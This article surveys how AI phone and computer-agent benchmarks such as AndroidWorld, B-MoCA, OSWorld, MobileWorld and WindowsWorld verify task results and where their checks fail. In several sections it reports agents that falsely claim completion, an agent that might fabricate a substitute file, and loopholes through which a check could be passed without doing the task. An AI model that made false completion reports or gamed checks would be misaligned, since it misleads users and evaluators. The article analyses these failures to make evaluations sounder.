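Both tasks had hard and easy versions. To add an expense, the agent had to choose a category from a row of buttons. "Housing" and "Social" were visible immediately, but "Food" and "Other" appeared only after scrolling sideways, which M3A never discovered it could do. Depending on the version, editing a note meant adding text at the top or bottom, or replacing the existing text. To replace text, the agent had to long-press, select and delete it before typing. The constant seed had selected a hard version of the note task,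 so someone testing only that version would have concluded that the agent could not edit notes.

M3A's results varied even between runs with the same seed, because the model did not always respond in the same way. Three full runs with three different seeds therefore mix variation from the seed with variation from the model, and only repeated runs with the same seed can separate the two.

Changing the phone seems to have mattered less. On an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12, M3A scored 28.4%, which is within the range of scores from the three seeds. This was a single run of one agent, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

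Newer agents' scores still vary from seed to seed. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran several of these agents on AndroidWorld with three seeds each. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 57.8% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, higher than the standard deviation of about 3.7 points across M3A's three runs. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model trained to operate phones, averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

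Their two best agents averaged 71.8% and 70.7%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.3. With three runs each, a gap of 1.1 points is too small to show which agent is better. Rawles and colleagues recommend reporting the average across seeds. Evaluators should also give each agent the same seeds, since otherwise one may get easier versions of the tasks.

### Composite tasks and half points

Because each task has its own setup and check, an evaluator can join two tasks into a harder one. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must create a note with a given name and text in the app Markor, then send the note's contents to a phone number. The checker runs two tests and averages them:

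score = (note exists with the right text + message exists with the right number and text) / 2

Each test returns 0 or 1, so the score can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Rawles and colleagues use the same formula for a task that asks the agent to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app. Partial credit helps developers see gradual improvement on tasks their agent can't yet complete.

Fractional scores also change the meaning of "success rate" from the share of tasks the agent completed to its average score. M3A's published 30.6% matches 35.5 points out of 116, and whole tasks alone can't produce it, since 35 successes would give 30.2% and 36 would give 31.0%. Four of the nine agent scores in the main AndroidWorld results imply a half point in this way. The other five could also include half points, because two halves add up to a whole.

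Each half point adds 0.43 percentage points to an AndroidWorld score, so the effect is small there. It could be much larger on a benchmark made up mostly of composite tasks. An agent that finished only the first part of every two-part task would score 50% on those tasks without completing any request. Tasks that involve several apps are becoming more common. Gu and colleagues put the share of multi-app tasks at 9.5% in AndroidWorld and 62.2% in MobileWorld, a newer phone benchmark.

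A half point is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show which part the agent completed, and the parts can differ greatly in difficulty. The parts can also depend on each other. If the agent makes a typo in the note and then correctly shares the note by text, the typo appears in both places and the score is 0. An agent that never creates the note but types the correct text straight into a message gets 0.5.

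Half points also make false completions harder to count. If an agent writes the note, doesn't send the message and reports success, its report is false, because the user asked for both. An evaluator who counts every score above 0 as a success would miss the false report. A full score is the sensible threshold for judging completion claims.

*OS-Omni* combines the checks for tasks that span apps but also reports the result of each one. An evaluator can then see whether a failure occurred in the app that held the information, in the app that should have received it, or in the transfer between them. This gives developers more detail than an average does, and the evaluator can still require every part to pass for the task to count as a success.

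### The same procedure for agents that don't use the screen

A checker that reads stored data can also score agents that never look at the screen. Gu and colleagues gave coding agents access to an Android phone through adb alone, so the agents typed commands and read text output, with no screenshots or UI tree. The agents attempted the AndroidWorld tasks and a new suite of 45 tasks suited to the command line, such as deleting every installer file in the Downloads folder or listing the apps that have permission to use the phone's location.

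The suite uses AndroidWorld's TaskEval interface. A setup function adds the records and fills any blanks in the request. A given task and seed always produce the same records and request wording. Three published seeds (7, 30 and 1234) turn the 45 tasks into 135 versions. For many questions, the setup function also computes the expected answer and saves it for the check. For tasks about the phone itself, it controls details such as which apps have a permission and how long the phone appears to have been running.

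Every check returns 0 or 1. When a task requires both a change on the phone and an answer, the suite checks each, and the agent must pass both to score 1. The checks are deterministic, so the same end state and answer always get the same verdict. They don't call a language model or use the network, so a model update or server outage can't change a score.

Gu and colleagues also ran three screen-based agents on the suite with the same checks. These agents passed between 22.2% and 33.3% of the tasks, while three command-line agents passed between 60.7% and 68.9%. The researchers selected the tasks to favour commands, so the gap is weak evidence about phone use in general. The results do show that one set of checks can compare agents that work in completely different ways.

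The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of zero, passing 31 of the 45 tasks with each seed. But its score in each of the suite's five categories varied between seeds, so it did not pass the same 31 tasks each time.

A deterministic check can still be wrong, and if it is, it makes the same mistake every time. In one of the suite's tasks, the agent must delete all expenses under $1. The setup creates about 20 expenses between $1 and $100, plus three to five under $1. The check passes the run if no expenses under $1 remain.

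An agent would pass this check with all three seeds if it deleted every expense in the app, or if it raised each small expense to exactly $1 and deleted nothing. The check doesn't cover the larger expenses, which serve as noise. Since the setup function creates those expenses, it could save a copy, and the check could then require the app to contain exactly those expenses after the run.

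## Where the checker reads the result

The check on cheap expenses is short because the app keeps its expenses in a database that the checker can open. Many tasks leave no database record. A checker for "turn Wi-Fi off" reads a system setting, while a checker for a running stopwatch must rely mostly on the screen. These kinds of evidence differ in how long they last, what access a program needs to read them, and how they mislead.

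### What AndroidWorld's checkers read

AndroidWorld's task list gives a validation method for each of the 116 tasks, but 13 of the labels don't seem to match the checks. The list labels nine questions about the user's calendar "database query", although the published definition of one of them compares the agent's answer with expected text. It also labels four tasks that change the phone's state "string match", although Rawles and colleagues publish checks for two of them that read system state or a database. The third column below moves these 13 tasks to the labels that appear to fit them.

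| What the checker reads | Tasks as labelled | Tasks after correction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| App database | 50 | 43 | Delete a named recipe |
| Files | 24 | 24 | Take one photo |
| A file and a database | 1 | 1 | Create a note and text its contents |
| System state | 14 | 16 | Turn Bluetooth on |
| UI tree | 7 | 7 | Run the stopwatch |
| The agent's answer | 20 | 25 | Count the to-do items due next week |
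| **Total** | **116** | **116** | |

On the corrected count, 91 tasks change something on the phone, and for 84 of them the checker doesn't need the UI tree. This share partly reflects the choice of apps, since the benchmark includes only apps that can keep their data on the device.

### App databases

Many Android apps keep their records as rows in SQLite, a database system that stores its tables in an ordinary file. The checker opens the file and runs a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving rows. If the task was to add an expense, the checker looks for a row with the right name and amount. If the task was to delete a calendar event, the check passes when the query returns no row for that event. For a playlist in the media player VLC, the order of the files matters, so the checker compares the whole list with the requested one.

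*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early phone benchmark with 131 tasks, checks some alarms by reading the clock app's database. For an alarm at 10:30 on every weekday, the program looks for hour 10, minutes 30 and "daysofweek" 31. The last number adds up the values of the chosen days, with Monday counting as 1, Tuesday as 2, Wednesday as 4, Thursday as 8 and Friday as 16. Saturday counts as 32 and Sunday as 64, so a weekend alarm has the value 96.

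Whoever writes such a check has to work out what each of the app's values means, and it is easy to make a mistake. For example, the published criteria for an alarm at 13:30 on weekends give the hour as 10. The error may be only in the table, but if it is also in the code, the check rejects every correct alarm and accepts an alarm set for the wrong time.

A database row is still there for the checker to read after the agent leaves the screen or closes the app, and it doesn't depend on the phone's language or the app's layout. The main obstacle is that Android keeps each app's database in a private folder, so a checker generally needs root access, meaning administrator rights over the device. Evaluators can easily get this on an emulator, but most phones on sale don't allow it.

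A matching row in Android's message database also doesn't prove that a message was sent, because the database includes drafts and failed messages, with each row marked by status. A check that compares only the phone number and text could therefore pass a message that was never sent. AndroidWorld's pseudocode for SendSms compares only those two values, though the function that fetches the messages may already leave out drafts and failed messages.

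### Files

Notes, photos, recordings and drawings are often saved as files. The checker tests whether a file exists at the expected path and, if the request specifies the contents, compares those too. To check that the agent moved a file, it can look in both the old folder and the new one. Rawles and colleagues reuse the same file check for file managers, note-taking apps and media players, because the test doesn't depend on which app wrote the file.

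Files last as long as database rows and are often easier to reach, because adb can read shared folders such as Pictures and Downloads without root access.

However, checking only that a result exists is a weak test. *DevicesWorld* reports that in 45.1% of the runs where agents wrongly claimed completion, the main fault was that the required file, record or device state existed but had the wrong contents. For example, some files had the wrong structure, and some spreadsheets lacked required fields. A checker that only looked for a file with the right name could have passed many of these runs.

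Checking for an exact path can also be too strict. The two software engineers who provided AndroidWorld's human score failed some tasks because of small errors such as a wrong file extension. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the request. A user who asks for a note called "receipt.md" may need that exact name, while another user wouldn't notice a different extension.

The evaluator also has to know where the app saves its files. Ying and colleagues dropped a camera task from one of their speed comparisons because the check had looked in the wrong directory when testing both versions of the agent.

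### System settings

Android itself, rather than any one app, manages Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, screen brightness and the list of installed apps. adb has commands that print these values, usually without root access. Lee and colleagues run such a command and search its output with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. Zhang and colleagues use the command that lists installed packages to check whether an agent has installed or removed an app.

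Settings are probably the most dependable evidence on a phone. App updates rarely affect them, and they can reveal when the screen is misleading, as when the brightness slider looked full to Coati but wasn't.

A setting has few possible values, though, so it may already match the request, in which case an agent that does nothing passes the check. AndroidWorld seems to include six such tasks on purpose. Their names end in "Verify", they use the same requests as the ordinary versions, and Rawles and colleagues mention tasks in which the agent only has to confirm a setting. Coati made its slider error in the "Verify" version of the maximum-brightness task, which it failed in all three trials. If the brightness started at the maximum, Coati would have passed by leaving it alone.

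### System logs

Android and its apps write a log of events, mainly for developers. Each line has a tag naming the component that wrote it. Lee and colleagues filter the log by tag and then match the remaining lines against a regular expression. For "open the calendar app", they look for a line that records Android starting the calendar. For "create alarm at 10:30 am", they look for a line that gives the next alarm time as 10:30:00.

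Logs suited this benchmark because its 45 setups had different languages, icon positions, text sizes and phone models. Button labels change with the language, but log messages usually don't. adb can read the log without root access, and the log also records events that leave no other trace, such as opening a particular page in an app.

A log shows what happened at some moment, which may differ from the end state. For "delete alarm at 9 am", the published pattern is just "Removed alarm", which would also match if the agent deleted a different alarm, or deleted the right one and then restored it. The pattern for a new alarm could miss a correct result. It depends on the *next* alarm time, so an earlier alarm that was already on could hide the new one. This benchmark starts every run from the same saved phone state, which reduces both risks but ties the pattern to that state.

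Log messages can also disappear or change. Android overwrites old lines when the log is full, and developers can reword a message in any update because users never see it.

### The UI tree

When reading stored state is impractical, AndroidWorld checks the UI tree instead. It does this for seven tasks: three small games on a web page, two stopwatch tasks, a timer that the agent must set but not start, and a contact form that the agent must fill in but not save.

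The contact form shows why a checker can't always rely on a database. When an agent saves a contact, the app writes a row with the name and number, which a query can find later. Before that, the details exist only in the form's text boxes. In this task the agent is asked not to save, so a query would find no new contact even after a perfect run. The checker has to read the text boxes instead, which it can do only while the form is on the screen. If the agent fills in the form correctly and then goes back to the home screen, the checker can't verify the result.

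Running a stopwatch doesn't create a saved record for the user. AndroidWorld checks the UI tree, which shows whether the time is counting and which buttons are available. Lee and colleagues instead look for a log line that the clock app writes when the stopwatch starts. That line remains if the agent leaves the app, but it also remains if the agent pauses the stopwatch. The UI tree is therefore better evidence of whether the stopwatch is running at the time of the check.

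Similarly, a calculator task in *B-MoCA* that asks for the harmonic mean of 4 and 5 passes if the displayed result starts with "4.44". For the sum of the first five Fibonacci numbers, the formula on the screen must be either "0+1+1+2+3" or "1+1+2+3+5", because the sequence commonly starts at either 0 or 1. An agent that entered the same numbers in reverse order would fail.

Reading the UI tree doesn't require root access, but some apps, commonly games and those with custom-drawn screens, expose little or nothing in it. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with some apps built on WebView, a component that displays web pages inside an app. Wording and layout also change between versions and languages. Checks that use an element's internal identifier, or a property such as "checked", are less likely to break than checks that use its label.

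### Watching the screen during the run

Two phone benchmarks from 2024 relied much more on the screen, and Wu and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still uses similar conditions.

*MobileAgentBench* has 100 tasks in ten simple open-source apps. Its checker compares the UI tree with the success condition while the agent is still working. If the task is to open a settings page, the run succeeds when that page appears, whatever the agent did before. Continuous checking shows at which step the agent reached the goal and whether it stopped in time. It also makes the benchmark usable with agents that never stop by themselves.

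Saving a note is harder to check this way. The app may show a brief message and stay on the same page, so the UI tree looks the same before and after the save. The checker can't open another page to look, because that would disturb the agent. The benchmark therefore also uses a small helper app that reports every button click. The helper runs as an accessibility service, a type of Android program that can observe and operate other apps to assist people with disabilities. The run passes if the UI tree shows the right text and a click on "save" follows.

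The helper gets clicks from Android instead of working them out from the coordinates of each tap. Developers can make a button's touchable area larger than the visible button, so a tap just outside the border may still work, and a calculation based on the border would miss it.

Clicking "save" doesn't prove that the app saved anything, but agents often assume it does. In *DevicesWorld*, failing to confirm the result of such an action was the main fault in 19.7% of GPT-5.5's wrong completion claims. A checker that accepts the click as proof can make the same mistake. Reading the app's database would avoid this and leave the agent on its current page, but it requires root access and knowledge of how the app stores its notes.

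### Comparing screens with a recording

In LlamaTouch, Zhang and colleagues compare a run, after it ends, with a recorded demonstration in which a person has marked the parts of the screen that matter. In the shopping-cart task, one marked part is the text "Your cart is empty". Their program searches the agent's recorded screens for matches in two stages.

1. It looks for a screen that serves the same function as the marked one. It compares the names of the activities, which are the units that Android apps use to organise their screens. Because some apps use one activity for many screens, it can also convert the text of both screens into numerical representations and measure their similarity. A score above 0.85 counts as a match.
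2. On a matching screen, it looks for the marked elements. Most must match exactly, including properties such as whether a box is ticked. For some text boxes a similar meaning is enough, so "Excel" can match "Microsoft Excel".

A run passes if it matches every marked item in the right order. The 496 tasks have 1,379 marked items: 698 elements that must match exactly, 490 activity names, 99 actions, 82 items that allow an approximate match, and ten that concern stored system state. Those last ten only check whether an app is installed.

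The published rates imply that LlamaTouch passed 96 of the 121 runs that human reviewers passed (79%), along with 75 runs that the reviewers failed. About 44% of its 171 passes were therefore wrong by the reviewers' standard. It still agreed with the reviewers on about 95% of all runs, again because the agents failed most tasks.

An agent might pass through the marked screen without completing the task, for instance with the wrong item selected, if nobody marked the selection. The check can also fail a run when the requested result is already in place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to delete YouTube from a phone that doesn't have it. If the annotator marked the tap on "Uninstall" as essential, no run on that phone can pass, even though the app is absent.

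### Servers behind an app

For email, shopping and social media, the record that matters is usually on a company's server, and the phone holds only a copy. The app may show an order or a comment before the server has accepted it. Reading the phone's database then gives the same misleading answer as reading the screen.

The server's own data is better evidence. Yin and colleagues could read it in their browser tests because they had built the websites. An evaluator who doesn't control the server needs a test account and a way to query it, and must reset the account to the same state before each run. The company that runs the service can also change it at any time.

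Few early benchmarks checked results by reading cloud state. Rawles and colleagues compare AndroidWorld with 23 other datasets and environments and list only two that do so: WorkArena, which covers business software in a browser, and OSWorld, which covers desktop computers.

### Desktops and several devices at once

OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, has 369 desktop tasks. It splits a check into getters and a comparison function. Each getter fetches one piece of state, such as a file, the browser's cookies or the UI tree, and the comparison function tests what was fetched.

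In one task, a user wants to remove the tracking data that Amazon may have saved. The getter collects the browser's cookies, and the comparison function checks that none of them belongs to Amazon's domain. For a spreadsheet task, one getter can fetch the agent's file and another can fetch a correct copy for the function to compare it with.

Evaluators can recombine these parts instead of writing each check from scratch. The same file getter works for a spreadsheet, a presentation or a photo, with a different comparison function for each. Comparison with a correct copy may fail a spreadsheet that satisfies the user, such as one with the right totals in a different column. Phone checks usually avoid this problem because database rows allow less variation than documents.

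*DevicesWorld* builds on AndroidWorld and OSWorld and adds a simulated smart home. Its 6,140 tasks each involve up to four devices. One task might require a note on a phone, a structured data file on a Linux computer and a scheduled action for a household appliance.

On Android, the checker can inspect messages, contacts, calendars, notes and other app data. On Linux, it reads files and browser state. In the smart home, it reads device states and scheduled actions. A task succeeds only if every required condition holds.

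The best of five agent systems completed only 12.5% of a fixed evaluation set, and none completed a task that involved all three environments. About 28.7% of failed runs still met at least one condition. A checker that read only one device could have passed some of those runs, for example when the agent changed the smart home correctly but wrote the wrong reply on the phone.

Checking each device separately can also reveal that an agent wrote the correct text on the wrong device. Some agents wrote their result on the phone that had supplied the information, although the request named a second phone.

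### Reading too early

An app can show a change before writing it to disk. Some apps keep an edit in memory until the user leaves the page. SQLite can also put recent changes in a second file, called a write-ahead log, and merge them into the main file later. A checker that copies only the main file may read the old data and fail a correct run.

Copying both files solves the second problem, but unsaved edits are harder to handle. Leaving the page may prompt the app to save, but then the checker has done part of the agent's work. Forcing the app to close may discard the edit. Some OSWorld checks press the keyboard shortcut for saving before they read a document, so an agent with correct but unsaved edits gets credit even if the task required it to save.

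Restarting the device before the check is risky for the same reason. Ying and colleagues found that their agent Coati's record of its own task was empty after a restart because the agent had not forced the data to disk. They fixed this in Coati, but an evaluator usually can't change how someone else's app saves its data.

Screens also take time to update. Lee and colleagues found that reading too soon could capture a half-finished transition or delay the success signal, so they read the screen once every three seconds. Instagram needed up to 30 seconds because changing the phone's language made it load more data. A fixed wait is simple, but it wastes time on fast screens and may be too short for slow ones.

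The alternative is to repeat the check until it passes or a time limit expires. This works for a result that should appear, such as a new contact, but not for a condition that already holds at the first reading, such as "the agent sent no other message". The check would pass immediately and would miss a delayed message that appeared a moment later.

The timing of the check also affects what a pass means. B-MoCA ends a run as soon as the success condition holds. The agent can't undo its work after that, and it gets credit without claiming completion, so the score doesn't show whether it knew it had finished. AndroidWorld reads the state after the agent stops. An agent that adds the right contact and then deletes it by mistake fails there, but would pass under B-MoCA's rule.

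### When the check disturbs the agent

Reading the screen can interfere with the agent. Coati, for example, is an agent that runs on the phone as an accessibility service. Evaluators often fetch the UI tree with uiautomator, an Android testing tool. Ying and colleagues found that checking results with uiautomator suspended Coati's service, so they switched to reading state through the agent. They don't report how often the suspensions happened or how many runs they affected.

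An agent that loses its accessibility service mid-task can't see or tap the screen, so the evaluator would record a failure that the measurement had caused. Agents that run on a separate computer and send taps through adb don't depend on an accessibility service in this way, so using the same checker for both types could put the agents that do at a disadvantage.

The conflict could also affect *MobileAgentBench*, which reads the screen with uiautomator and collects clicks through an accessibility service during the same run. Unless the setup prevents the suspension, the checker could miss the click on "save" required to pass a run, although the paper describes its checking as free of side effects.

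Reading through the agent avoids the suspension but makes the check less independent, because a fault in the agent's software can also affect the evidence. Coati, for example, displays its progress in a window on top of other apps, and Android marks everything under a touchable window as invisible. With that window in place, the UI tree contained two of the screen's 63 elements, so a checker that relied on it would have found almost nothing on a screen that looked normal to a person. When Ying and colleagues let touches pass through the window, the tree contained 62.

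For tasks that leave a stored record, the evaluator can avoid the conflict by reading databases, files and settings through adb, which doesn't involve the accessibility system. For a stopwatch or an unsaved form, the safest time to run uiautomator is after the agent has stopped and before anything else changes the screen.

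## Tasks that stored state alone cannot settle

If a user asks how many runs they logged this week, a right answer and a wrong one can leave the phone in the same state. When a request is impossible, the phone may also look the same whether the agent reported the obstacle or got stuck in a menu. Commercial apps keep many of their records on servers that the evaluator usually can't read. Programs can still check many of these tasks, but they need evidence beyond the phone's stored data.

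### Checking an answer

Rawles and colleagues compute the expected answer from the planted records with one of three functions: "count", "sum" or "identity", which returns a value unchanged.

Suppose the setup plants these invented events in the calendar:

| Title | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Data Dive | October 15 | 30 minutes |
| Budget Review | October 15 | 60 minutes |
| Team Lunch | October 17 | 45 minutes |

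For a question about October 15, the first two events are relevant and the third is noise. Counting the relevant events gives 2, summing their lengths gives 90 minutes, and the identity function returns their titles.

Comparing the result with the agent's reply is harder, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. AndroidWorld deals with this by specifying the answer format in the question. One task asks for a single integer, and the published check converts the reply to an integer before comparing it. Python's conversion accepts "2" but raises an error for "two" or "2 activities". Another task asks for event titles only, separated by commas. A plain text comparison would fail an agent that listed the right titles in a different order. Splitting the reply at commas and ignoring the order would solve this, as long as no title contains a comma.

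*APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated commercial apps, specifies the fields and data types each answer needs. If the agent replies in ordinary prose, a separate component extracts those fields, and a program scores them without calling a language model. The agent can also supply the fields directly, which avoids the risk of extraction misreading a correct reply.

The evaluator can't control the correct answer to some questions. In *MobileWorld*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask the agent for the driving distance to Tianjin as a single integer and compare its reply with a stored value. If the map gets its routes from a live service, the correct distance can change after the evaluator has stored it.

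These checks read what the agent wrote, but they verify it instead of trusting it. The reply "2" passes only if it matches a number that the program computed independently. A completion claim such as "done" contains no value to compare, and an agent can write it whether or not it succeeded.

An agent can still guess correctly. If a count is equally likely to be any of five values, a blind guess is right one time in five. Using three independent versions of the task reduces the chance of guessing all three answers correctly to 0.8%.

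### Hidden state and tasks with two results

Of the 45 tasks that Gu and colleagues wrote for command-line agents, six are questions about what they call hidden device state, meaning facts that apps don't normally show, such as which background processes are running. Checking the answers is not especially difficult, because adb can print the same information for the evaluator as for the agent. "Hidden" is slightly too strong a word for at least one of the six, the question about which apps may use the phone's location, because Android's settings include a page that lists them.

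Nine other tasks combine information from several apps. To answer "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?", the agent must compare message times with calendar entries. The evaluator has to add both to the device and make sure at least one message clearly falls inside or outside a meeting, since a text that arrives exactly as a meeting ends would make the question ambiguous.

For tasks that need both a change and an answer, the suite's two checks catch different errors. Suppose the agent has to delete every installer file in the Downloads folder and report how many it deleted. An answer check alone would pass an agent that counts the files correctly but deletes none, and a state check alone would pass one that deletes them all but miscounts. *APPSim-Bench* calls such tasks hybrid and also requires both checks to pass. For the Downloads task, the program must save the expected count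 before the run, because a successful agent leaves no files to count.

### Tasks that the agent should refuse

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 tasks in 17 Windows applications, includes some tasks that no agent can complete because a web address is invalid, a file is missing, or a site requires a login that the agent doesn't have. One task is to download a configuration file from a project page that doesn't exist. In all of these tasks, the agent should stop and report failure with an action called FAIL.

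GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 25% of the impossible tasks when its screenshots had numbered labels on the controls, 8% when it had screenshots plus a UI tree, and none when it had screenshots alone. Every published rate for these tasks is a multiple of one twelfth, which implies that there were only 12 of them. The 25% is therefore three tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 57%. Three correct rejections also conflict with the model's overall score in the same setup, which was 0.55%, or one success in 181 tasks.

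The highest score on impossible tasks, 50%, went to UiPath Screen Agent, an automation product running Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues explain that this agent often judged tasks incomplete. Its published rates are consistent with six correct refusals and only one success on the possible tasks. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on impossible tasks, so the score means little without the rate of wrong refusals on possible ones. An evaluation could give each request twice, with and without the necessary file, and require the agent to complete the task in the first case and refuse in the second.

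A state check contributes less here than usual, because the correct end state is often the same as the starting state. To pass a refusal, an evaluator should establish four things:

- The agent explicitly reported failure. If it simply ran out of steps, the files may look the same, but the user learns nothing.
- The agent didn't invent a substitute. Unable to download the configuration file, it might write its own and save it under the requested name. A checker can catch this by testing that no such file exists.
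- The report names the real obstacle. A user who hears that the network is down, when in fact the page doesn't exist, will try to fix the wrong problem.
- The task was still impossible. Someone could have created the missing project page since the evaluator wrote the request.

Ordinary code can test the first two and often the fourth. The third depends on how the agent words its explanation, so checking it requires either a fixed list of reasons for the agent to choose from or a model judge. *WindowsWorld* uses a model judge for all its tasks. Li and colleagues compared that judge with human graders on 100 tasks, but none of them were impossible, so the judge's accuracy on refusals is unknown.

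### What AndroidWorld's choice of apps leaves out

AndroidWorld uses only apps that need no login and store their data locally, so its scores represent a narrower range of phone use. Four apps (the calendar, the settings app, the note-taking app Markor and a recipe manager) account for 59 of its 116 tasks. None of its 20 apps is for online shopping, banking, team chat or social media.

A score of 86% on AndroidWorld therefore measures how well an agent handles personal records and phone settings. It doesn't measure how the agent handles a sign-in page, an advertisement that covers a button, or a product that sells out during checkout. *AndroidDaily* (2026) has 350 tasks in 94 widely used closed-source Android apps. AndroidWorld's state checks don't work on these apps because the evaluator can't read their server databases or complete UI trees.

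*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how much the choice of app matters by keeping the request and success condition fixed and changing only the app. The benchmark pairs 100 task templates, 48 of them based on AndroidWorld tasks, with 11 of AndroidWorld's apps and 41 new ones. Because apps store their data differently, the setup and the check have to work for each of the 520 pairings. The benchmark still can't measure performance in apps whose results the evaluator can't read.

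### Running the server as well as the app

Kong and colleagues use open-source services in place of commercial ones and run the servers themselves. Mattermost replaces the workplace chat service Slack, Mastodon replaces X, and the open-source shop Mall4Uni provides the shopping tasks. The emulated phone, the servers and the checker all run in one container, a packaged environment that behaves the same on different computers.

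In one MobileWorld task, the agent has to reply with a given sentence to a Mastodon post about moussaka. The checker fetches the reply from the server's database and compares its text with that sentence. If the reply appears on the phone but never reaches the server, the run fails.

Of the 201 tasks, 95 use a check of this kind. Another 74 read the phone's storage, 22 compare an answer, and ten use callbacks, code that the researchers added to an app to record what happens in it. For example, a callback writes a line to a file whenever the contents of a shopping cart change. Adding callbacks requires the app's source code, so it isn't an option for most commercial apps.

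The best agent in the original paper, which combined GPT-5 with a smaller model for locating buttons, completed 51.7% of the tasks. In 2026, Gu and colleagues ran newer agents on 117 tasks that don't involve asking the user questions or using special outside tools. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.9%, compared with 71.8% on AndroidWorld. The gap was much larger for Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 13.3%, compared with 57.8% on AndroidWorld.

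The unfamiliar apps are only one possible reason for these drops. MobileWorld's tasks are also longer. An agent using GPT-5 took 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. A Mattermost score is also only indirect evidence of how well an agent would do on Slack, which has a different interface.

### Building replicas of commercial apps

A replica can look more like the original while still giving the evaluator control of its data. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneWorld*, built 34 Android replicas of consumer apps, starting from screenshots and recordings of people using the real ones. They worked in four steps:

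1. A vision model sorted the screenshots into about 25 to 30 types of page per app, such as search or profile pages. A program counted how often people visited each type and moved from one to another.
2. The researchers turned important actions into rules about data. For example, tapping "favourite" must add the item to the user's collection.
3. A coding agent built the app, starting with the most-visited pages. It then installed the app, tested it and repaired what didn't work.
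4. People tested the main workflows.

Each replica keeps its fixed content separate from the user's changes. Favourites, messages and orders go into a SQLite database that both the app and the checker read. A reset restores the same starting data before each task.

Liu and colleagues audited four replicas against the recordings. Of the recorded page visits, 97.7% were to pages that the replicas displayed, 92.4% to pages that users could navigate to in the replicas, and only 73.0% to pages whose functions the replicas fully reproduced. The recordings leave out anything their users never opened, so coverage of the whole app is probably lower.

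There is some evidence that practice in replicas carries over to real phones. Agents trained partly in replicas and partly in real apps completed 45.3% of 150 tasks on real phones, while agents trained only in real apps completed 40.7%, a difference of seven tasks. This doesn't establish that an agent's score in a replica predicts its score in the original app.

Other projects make different compromises. For *OpenMobile-2* (2026), people repeatedly compared 35 replica apps with the live ones and corrected the differences. *MobileGym* (2026) can save its whole simulated environment as one structured record, so the environment can be reset exactly. In *APPSim-Bench*, which includes simulated versions of WeChat and the food-delivery app Ele.me, the evaluator fixes all server data in advance. This prevents advertisements and recommendations from affecting the results, but it also means the benchmark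 doesn't test whether agents can deal with them.

Benchmarks that use replica apps don't always check the apps' state. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 iPhone apps built around one fictional person. A food order in one app produces a charge in the banking app and a receipt in the email app. Although the researchers control this data, a model judge scores the 133 tasks from screenshots, the agent's actions and its final answer.

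Some of the requests would be hard to check from stored state alone. One asks for "a full picture of my finances". A program could verify the balances but could not easily decide whether the summary was complete. Other requests, such as making a restaurant reservation for two at 7 PM, seem well suited to a state check. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 52% of the tasks when it had both screenshots and a list of screen elements, and 26% with screenshots alone.

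### Reading the screens of real apps

Evaluators testing agents on real apps usually have to judge the results by what appears on the screen. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) does this for 340 tasks in English and Chinese, covering 58 third-party apps. One group of tasks uses the food-delivery app Deliveroo. In the hardest of these, the agent must put one small and two medium portions of fries in the basket.

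For tasks within a single app, the evaluation has two stages. First, a program extracts text from the screenshots, starting with the last, and searches for words that a person has marked as essential. If no screenshot contains them, the run fails. Otherwise, a model judge uses the screenshots and actions to decide whether the run succeeded.

The first stage takes little compute, but it can only rule runs out. For a request to turn on notification history, the essential words are "notification" and "history", which would appear on the settings page whether the switch was on or off, so the model judge has to decide whether the run succeeded.

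*UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, runs 116 tasks on physical Apple devices in 36 apps, including Amazon, Spotify and TikTok. They considered checking databases and files but decided against it, because each app would need its own queries and some tasks, such as those in Maps, still couldn't be checked that way. Instead, they combine rules about screen text with questions to a vision model. A rule can require a label to be the closest text to a certain value, or check that a time falls within the requested range. The vision model checks details that text can't show, such as the colour of a product in the cart. Some tasks need checks on several screens, for example when a calendar event has too many attendees to fit on one.

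The researchers adjusted each task's conditions until the conditions agreed with human judgment on five successful and failed runs by people. This is a useful test, but agents may fail in ways that people don't. The best agent completed 40% of the tasks.

Real apps also make it harder to restore the starting conditions. Restoring an emulator snapshot removes an alarm set on the device but not a subscription recorded on a company's server. In *SPA-Bench*, Chen and colleagues have someone undo such changes by hand after each round of tests. Agrawal and colleagues reverse them with scripts that operate the app, for instance by unfollowing a podcast.

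*UINavBench* excludes tasks that require payment because their effects are too serious or too hard to reverse. It also excludes tasks that need a camera or other physical hardware. The agent can add a product to a real shopping cart, but the benchmark never tests whether it can buy one. Evaluators can test a complete purchase with pretend money on servers and replicas they control, which is a practical reason to use them even though they differ from the originals.

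### Requests with missing details

All the checks so far are for tasks where the request contains enough information or the agent can find the rest on the phone. In 45 MobileWorld tasks, the agent can't find everything it needs and is supposed to ask the user. For example, the user asks the agent to email Kevin, but Kevin's address isn't in the contacts or the email app.

Kong and colleagues create these tasks by writing a complete request and removing an essential detail, such as an address. They then check that the detail doesn't appear anywhere on the phone. If the agent asks a question, another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the user. They give it the missing detail and instruct it to decline unrelated questions.

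When a request leaves out the recipient's email address, a checker can test whether the email went to the right one. This indirectly tests whether the agent asked for the address, because it is unlikely to guess an unusual one. If the missing detail has only a few plausible values, such as the size of a coffee, the agent can more easily guess it, so a correct end state is weak evidence that the agent noticed that the detail was missing.

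GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 24.4%. Gemini averaged 0.36 questions per task, so it asked none in at least 64% of them.

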